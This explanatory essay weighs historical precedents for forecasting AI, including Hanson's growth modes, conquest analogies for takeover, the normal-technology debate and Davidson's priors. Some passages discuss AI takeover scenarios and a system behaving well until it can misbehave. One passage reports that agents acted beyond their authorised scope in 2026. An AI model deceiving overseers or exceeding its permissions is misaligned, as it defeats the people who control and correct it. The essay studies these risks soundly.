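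Hanson also estimated when the next mode might begin. Each mode expanded the economy by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings, which take 120 years at 15 years per doubling. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list, he wrote that the current mode had lasted about a century, so its successor would have been due around 2020. The estimate could easily be wrong by decades because it rests on only two completed modes, and Hanson claimed only that the evidence "weakly suggests" a change within a century.

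His forecasts show how uncertain the method is. In 1998 he expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. Two years later he suggested a doubling time measured in days. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the conditions he attached, that one takes the model of separate modes seriously and expects the next change to resemble the earlier ones.

The data may not even contain separate modes. The economist David Roodman, in an analysis for Open Philanthropy, describes growth as "super-exponential", meaning that the economy doubled faster, on average, as it grew larger. If so, there may be no new mode to come, though continued acceleration would also lead to extraordinary growth. Recent history fits neither pattern well. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, somewhat longer than Hanson's 15. In a forum discussion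 of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built a model of long-run growth conceded that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

Hanson's modes are also a doubtful precedent for a new species, because the same species hunted, farmed and built factories. Growth sped up because of new techniques and ways of organising, not because a new kind of agent arrived. The modes do show that growth rates have risen enormously before, which is evidence against treating today's rate as fixed.

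Population growth limits economic growth now, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that a population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. That limit might disappear if machines, which can be copied, could substitute for human labour. Copying is therefore a plausible cause of a fourth growth mode. The alien thought experiment also relies mainly on copying, so the two arguments are not independent evidence for rapid change.

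### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo looked for faster precedents in his essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), five years before *AI 2027*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men and entered the capital, Cusco, a year later. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal, a small and distant kingdom, control of important ports around the Indian Ocean.

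Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. The invaders knew little about the places they attacked, and they were divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's Spanish rivals eventually murdered him. Kokotajlo inferred that a fairly small group of AI systems might take over in favourable circumstances. He said that he was not a historian and the cases proved nothing about AI.

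Historians give the invaders less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories largely to disease and divisions among the native peoples, as well as to steel weapons. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. At the final siege, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived as the Incas were emerging from a civil war, and peoples the Incas had conquered joined him.

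Restall also rejects the idea that the conquest was soon complete. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Afonso won ports and sea routes in five years, but not a territorial empire. The conquests were therefore fast only if one counts from the landing to the capture of a capital, because resistance lasted much longer.

Other historians give technology more weight. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), argues that the Aztecs knew Spanish ships, steel and horses put them at a disadvantage. Afonso's victories also weaken the argument that disease explains the conquests, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections as Europeans. After readers pressed him about epidemics, Kokotajlo added that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

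The objection about allies is less damaging to Kokotajlo's view of AI than the objection about disease. There is no obvious reason why an AI takeover should coincide with an epidemic, but he expects AI systems to gain power through people who support them for their own purposes, such as companies seeking profit or governments that fear a rival. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to back Cortés against the Aztecs, and their descendants lived under Spanish rule for three centuries.

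The three cases are also all successes, and similar expeditions failed. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition and killed about half its men. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had failed to arrest Cortés, later led some 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The three cases show that such conquests are possible, but not how often they happen.

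The conquests show that tools and organisation can make one group of humans far more powerful than another, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the sources of human power. The conquests cannot show what greater intelligence does, because everyone involved was human.

### A class with few members

As with Hanson's growth modes, this class is very small. Besides the Neanderthals, modern humans outlasted the Denisovans, a related people known mainly from DNA, and perhaps a few other human populations. But these disappearances were all part of a single expansion out of Africa, so they are not independent cases. The replacements also took millennia. Farming, the better documented of Hanson's two transitions, took roughly 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain.

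The forecasters use the comparison to argue about what would follow superintelligence, not when it will arrive, so these long timescales are weak evidence against the dates in *AI 2027*. But the Neanderthal case doesn't support rapid change either, so anyone who cites evolution to argue for it has to rely on the claim about copying.

### Intelligence or power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the species comparison is wrong to focus on intelligence. Supporters often illustrate the comparison by placing mice, chimpanzees, ordinary people and Einstein on a line in order of intelligence, with AI soon passing them all. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure different species on one scale. They argue that AI's effects depend instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

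Humans have gained power mainly through knowledge and tools. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. They regard AI as another addition to human ability, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people.

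The AI Futures Project replies that a concept can be useful without being precise. It cites a humorous paper that uses the same objections to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. People can disagree about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. It may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about him or the shrew without knowing that.

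This answers the complaint about measurement well, but it does not address the argument from tools. That argument explains why humans are more powerful now than 50,000 years ago, but not why chimpanzees never built a similar civilisation, which must have something to do with their minds. Intelligence can therefore matter a great deal between species even if technology accounts for most of the differences within one.

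Whether people with AI can keep up with AI alone depends on what the people contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess, where the human partner adds almost nothing. As test cases, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting may be near its limit, but notes that the best method has changed repeatedly since the 1980s. Pundits gave way to individual "superforecasters", and then to teams with software. An observer at any of those stages could have mistaken the best method of the time for the limit.

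### Autonomy as a choice

Narayanan's main reply to the alien thought experiment was that "all of that is a choice". A system may be able to run a company, but it gains power only if people give it money, legal authority and permission to act unsupervised. He had told Undark the previous year that the idea of superintelligence "already presumes a loss of control". On Bankless he added that a contest between humans and AI would require all the AI systems to work together. He wants developers to design systems so that one can guard against another.

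Narayanan wants institutions to refuse AI such power, and they also have to pay for its mistakes. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about fares, a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him. Narayanan says a start-up now sells insurance against such errors, and he regards this insurance as a form of control. He thinks companies that removed oversight would gain only a little efficiency and would take on large risks.

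Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to earn trust in minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws because its owner had asked for paperclips as quickly as possible would never be given important tasks. But a system could get around this safeguard by behaving well until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to test it.

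Kokotajlo accepts that capability and power are separate in principle. People could refuse to grant AI power, but he thinks they would probably lose the argument once companies had superintelligence and could point to a rival country. He therefore wants people to make that choice before anyone builds superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that outside controls will keep working. It values them while AI is close to human level, and grants that they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent. It compares using them against a superintelligent opponent to an ordinary computer user taking precautions against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. An intelligence agency has good computer security but still has to worry about whether its staff are loyal. The strength of the analogy depends on how capable AI becomes, which the two camps dispute.

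People could also give up control without deciding to. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seemingly described a future where chief executives defer to AI on most major company decisions. The executives would keep their legal authority, and each could stop taking the advice. But if a company's competitors were all following good advice from AI, refusing it would put the company at a disadvantage. Ending this reliance may be much harder for a whole economy than for one firm. This could happen even if AI did not resemble a species or have goals of its own.

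In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. These reports weaken the reply from choice, because they show that agents can do more than they are permitted to do. But people had still chosen to run the agents and give them access to tools. The alien comparison requires AI systems that can maintain themselves and multiply against their developers' wishes, and the reports do not show that they can.

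More time could make the choice easier to enforce. Kokotajlo said on Bankless that he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away, because research on control and alignment would have longer to mature. Narayanan expects that research to accelerate over the next decade. When Kokotajlo asked what would happen if very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027, Narayanan conceded that without a matching acceleration in control research, "we're in a bad place". His confidence that people can keep AI a tool therefore depends partly on his forecast that they will have time to learn how.

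## Combining several precedents in one forecast

By November 2025 the two camps had roughly agreed on when each kind of precedent would apply. In their joint essay in Asterisk, they wrote that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be one if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Even Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen can therefore treat electricity as a fair guide to AI over the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrived in 2032, for example, their framework would have failed or would no longer be useful.

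Much of the disagreement over precedents is therefore about which kind of system is coming, and how soon. Makrehchi (2025) similarly asks whether AI will follow a path like that of electricity or computing, or lead to a genuine singularity. History alone cannot settle the question, because no past technology could do virtually everything that top humans do.

The agreement is only approximate. In a footnote, the forecasters add that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it spends a long time matching top humans at many jobs but not all. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework could still apply after strong AGI if it arrived gradually. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and doubt that a laboratory could build it without feedback from real use. If they are right, slow adoption would also delay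 strong AGI, and precedents for slow adoption would be evidence about when strong AGI will arrive as well as how quickly AI will spread.

### A weighted mixture

A forecaster who is unsure which kind of AI system is coming can divide the forecast among several reference classes. The first step is to choose one outcome to forecast. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, remarked that they were "asking very different questions". He was thinking about when AI would take over the last jobs, which depends on the most conservative adopters. She was thinking about where the first explosive consequences would appear, so both of their forecasts could come true.

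The outcome being forecast also has to stay fixed while people adapt to AI. Cotra described a proposal by the software developer Steve Newman to track the share of problems reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that are solved by AI instead of humans. Once AI can solve one type of problem, programmers will give it all the problems of that type, leaving only those it can't solve. The measure could then stall while AI kept improving. Forecasters can avoid this by setting a list of tasks in advance.

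Next, the forecaster lists the classes by a stated rule and works out from each how long the outcome took, counting the cases where it never happened. Each class then gets a weight, which is the probability that the new case will unfold through the same causes as the cases in that class. The combined forecast is a weighted mixture:

P(T ≤ t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

T is the time until the outcome, Fᵢ(t) is the share of cases in class i that reached it within t years, and wᵢ is the weight on that class. The weights add up to 1.

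New evidence changes the weights. If Lᵢ is the probability of seeing the evidence when class i is the right guide, Bayes' rule gives:

new wᵢ = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ)

A forecast that combines several precedents should give a range of dates, because the average can be misleading. If one precedent points to a delay of ten years and another to a delay of fifty, weighting them equally gives an average of thirty years, which matches neither precedent.

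### An invented forecast for office work

In the following example, whose numbers are all invented, a forecaster estimates the chance that half of a set of office tasks will be automated within ten years of a capable system's release. On the day of the release, the forecaster lists 200 tasks, such as matching invoices to orders and scheduling interviews. A system counts as capable if it can do at least 100 of them as well as an experienced clerk. A task counts as automated when most employers let software do it without a person checking each result.

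Her rule is to collect every attempt since 1850 to change how most workplaces in an industry worked, including the failures, and sort the attempts by who reorganised the work. Individual employers reorganised it when factories adopted electricity. Workers did so themselves when they started looking things up on the web, and a government directed the change when American industry converted to war production. The table gives the chance of reaching the outcome within each period.

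| Class or mixture | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers reorganise one by one | 2% | 10% | 45% |
| Workers adopt the tool themselves | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| One authority directs the change | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Slow-leaning weights (70%, 25%, 5%) | 8% | 20% | 51% |
| Fast-leaning weights (15%, 25%, 60%) | 34% | 58% | 76% |

With the slow-leaning weights, the ten-year figure is 0.70 × 10% + 0.25 × 35% + 0.05 × 80%, or just under 20%. These weights suit someone who thinks each employer will have to settle questions of liability and job changes for itself. The fast-leaning weights suit someone who expects strong AGI to plan and direct the change, much as a wartime government did.

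Changing only the weights nearly triples the ten-year forecast. The two forecasts differ by a factor of four at five years and by much less at twenty.

Better historical data would help only modestly. If research raised the ten-year figure for employers reorganising one by one from 10% to 20%, the two forecasts would rise only to 27% and 60%. The choice of classes also matters, because no weighting of them can put the ten-year forecast below 10% or above 80%. The correct forecast could lie outside that range if the forecaster left out the most relevant class.

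The two forecasts converge slowly, even when both are updated on the same evidence. Suppose that in a trial before its release, the system redesigns the work of a real office without human help. The forecaster thinks this result had a 10% chance of happening if employers will reorganise one by one, 30% if workers will adopt the tool themselves, and 60% if one authority will direct the change. Updating the weights raises the forecasts from 20% to 33% and from 58% to 70%, so the gap hardly narrows. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise them to 48% and 75%.

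This forecast starts from the release of a capable system and does not estimate when that will be. Adding an estimate of the release date requires combining whole distributions, because medians cannot simply be summed. Lifland gave an example on AXRP in August 2026. His median was about 2032 for AI that can fully automate coding and about 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The time until automated coding and the time from then to AGI both have a long tail of slow possibilities, which makes the median of their sum greater than the sum of their medians.

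### Davidson's estimate for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast the arrival of AGI without relying on a single analogy. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learned how much effort had gone into the research and that it had not yet produced AGI, meaning a program able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson asked what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

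Davidson treated each year of research as a trial that might have produced AGI. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out.

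Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, for which he consulted four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
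| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or more strictly below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the class he trusted most, he listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. He made his conservative estimate lower because a list of successes leaves out fields that failed. He claimed only that he could get a usable number from each of the four classes, not that they were the four most relevant.

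He settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Each failed year adds one to the 300, so after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%. Starting at 1 in 1,000 would have given 1.5% by 2036, and starting at 1 in 100 would have given 9%.

Davidson combined the four classes by judgement and put numerical weights only on the definitions of a trial. Counting years gave the 4%, counting each 1% increase in total research gave 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems gave 15%. He put an initial weight of 30% on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, and said he had set the weights "using intuition". His central estimate was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

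A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explanation objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" at building AGI was, and called the method useless. Davidson had a partial answer, which was that the trials need not be real events because the model amounts to a spread of guesses about how much effort AGI will take. But the result still depends heavily on the chance of success assumed for the first year, and the evidence for that number is weak.

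The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left. He deliberately left out of his model how close AI has come to AGI, so a year that produces a far more capable system counts as a failure, just like a year without progress. He presented the result as a starting point for people to adjust with evidence of how close AI is.

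Davidson's later work relies more on causes. In a 2023 report, he modelled how investment, computing power and automated research affect one another. His best guess was that about three years would pass between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. By 2026 he was arguing that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one, according to Forethought, the research organisation where he now works. That argument bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that progress depends on data from real use.

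### The search for sudden jumps

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for a different base rate, how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend. It measured these jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention raised it by 200 units five years after the last record, that would be 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that had passed gives a jump of 95 years.

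The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century. They included the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treated their figures as a loose upper bound. Even in these trends, clear jumps of that size came only about once per thousand years of data.

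Whether an event counts as a jump depends on what one measures and what trend one assumes. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also describes the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if one assumes steady percentage growth in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that allows for accelerating growth.

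Social outcomes can also change more smoothly than the technology behind them. Penicillin production rose enormously during World War II, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that many steps separate a technical advance from its effects, although one disease is weak evidence.

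Neither camp predicts a jump of this kind. The forecasters expect continuous progress that speeds up sharply. The accelerations that AI Impacts recorded are therefore more relevant to the debate than the jumps. After the invention of the printing press, for example, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

Grace's account of the missiles suggests how a gradual improvement can have a sudden effect. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, but a missile cannot cross an ocean until it reaches thousands of miles an hour. When rockets reached that threshold, the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Someone watching both trends could have predicted this. AI agents might have a similar threshold if employers cannot use them unsupervised until they are reliable enough. Years of improvement in their speed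 and skill could then affect the workplace all at once.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere studied the same question separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, and AI Impacts kept revising its own study until March 2021. Later work paid more attention to causes. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, the post's author agreed that scarce uranium and plutonium had limited the trial and error that normally precedes a useful invention, which helps explain why the atomic bomb arrived so suddenly. AI researchers can test most ideas on small models first, which is a reason to put less weight on the bomb as a precedent for AI.

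Davidson forecast the arrival of AGI, and AI Impacts mostly measured technical performance. Neither project estimated how long employers take to start using a capable system, so neither could supply the figures for the office example.

### Objections to weighting

The same history can produce either 20% or 58%, so a reader might reasonably doubt that the formula is useful. The weights are as subjective as the choice of a single analogy, and a figure such as 19.75% can make a guess look like a measurement. Davidson's admission about intuition supports this objection.

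Weighting the precedents at least shows where people disagree. In the office example, both sets of weights are applied to the same historical figures, and the choice between them depends on whether each employer will reorganise its own work or one authority will direct the change. People can look for evidence on that. If one person just cites electricity and another cites wartime production, they may not know whether they disagree about the past, the outcome or the kind of AI they expect. Publishing the forecast under both sets of weights also makes readers less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

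Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warning that anyone who mixes their worldview with that of *AI 2027* may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong "wholesale". This is a good argument against a scenario that takes its research speed from one camp and its adoption speed from the other without checking that the two are compatible. A weighted mixture avoids this problem by keeping each worldview whole and dividing the probability between them, which allows for the possibility that either is wholly wrong. In the office example, the slow-leaning weights put only 5% on the change being directed by one authority, but that 5% accounts for a fifth of the ten-year forecast.

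Both camps would rather reason from causes than average over precedents. A causal model can include things that no precedent contains, such as AI that does AI research. Davidson also accepts that his method is of little use when people can measure their progress towards a goal and how fast they are making it, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

Causal models can help someone choose weights, but they don't remove the need for weights or for judgement. Lifland said on AXRP that Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal had found real problems in the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*, and that he had adjusted it. He still thinks this kind of modelling is worthwhile. His forecast for when AI will fully automate coding remains very wide, with about a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it takes until the late 2030s or longer.

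### Observations that would shift the weights

An observation can change the weights only if it was more probable under one reference class, or one camp's view, than under another. High scores on today's standard tests don't meet this condition. In the joint essay, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every test that the developers of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 had reported. They disagree about how much one can learn about real work from such scores.

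Neither the forecasters nor Narayanan and Kapoor would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The forecasters think developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. An unreliable assistant in 2029 would therefore be only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though a highly reliable one in 2028 would support the forecasters.

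Narayanan told Cotra that if training on games and simulations carried over to open-ended work, that would count against his view that AI has to learn from real use. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a practical skill, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, purely or mostly in a laboratory.

Cotra asked about an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. His view would also shift a lot if a general assistant worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 for people to trust it with their email and flights.

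Cotra was most concerned about what happens inside AI companies. She described a case in which they let AI systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. To know whether this was happening, outsiders would need the companies to disclose how they use their systems, and he and Cotra both support measures to make that happen.

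The conversation was less clear about what would change Cotra's mind. She said that AI development could require anything from one brilliant algorithm to billions of data points for each job, and that needing more data would be safer because harms would first appear in smaller forms. By that reasoning, repeated failures to transfer skills from simulations to real work should move her towards Narayanan's view. She has since named productivity gains, automated decisions inside companies and rigorous tests of real-world impact as the most important indicators, according to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*.

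The two camps do not appear to have published the joint measures they were working on in November 2025. The AI Futures Project keeps its current forecasts on a public website, where readers can compare them with events. Narayanan and Kapoor helped start CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced the project. Its co-authors include Newman but nobody who wrote *AI 2027*.

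In the first CRUX test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The researchers took the result as an early warning that agents could flood app stores with spam, and they told Apple a month before publishing their results. The test is some evidence that agents can complete a practical task from start to finish, but one simple app is not enough to establish how reliably they do it.

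A later test is closer to the main dispute because it tested AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. For these two papers, at least, research judgement was still a bottleneck after AI had taken over the engineering, as both camps expect before strong AGI. The forecasters' account would deserve considerably more weight if agents began to produce research that the original authors accepted, across many questions and without human help.
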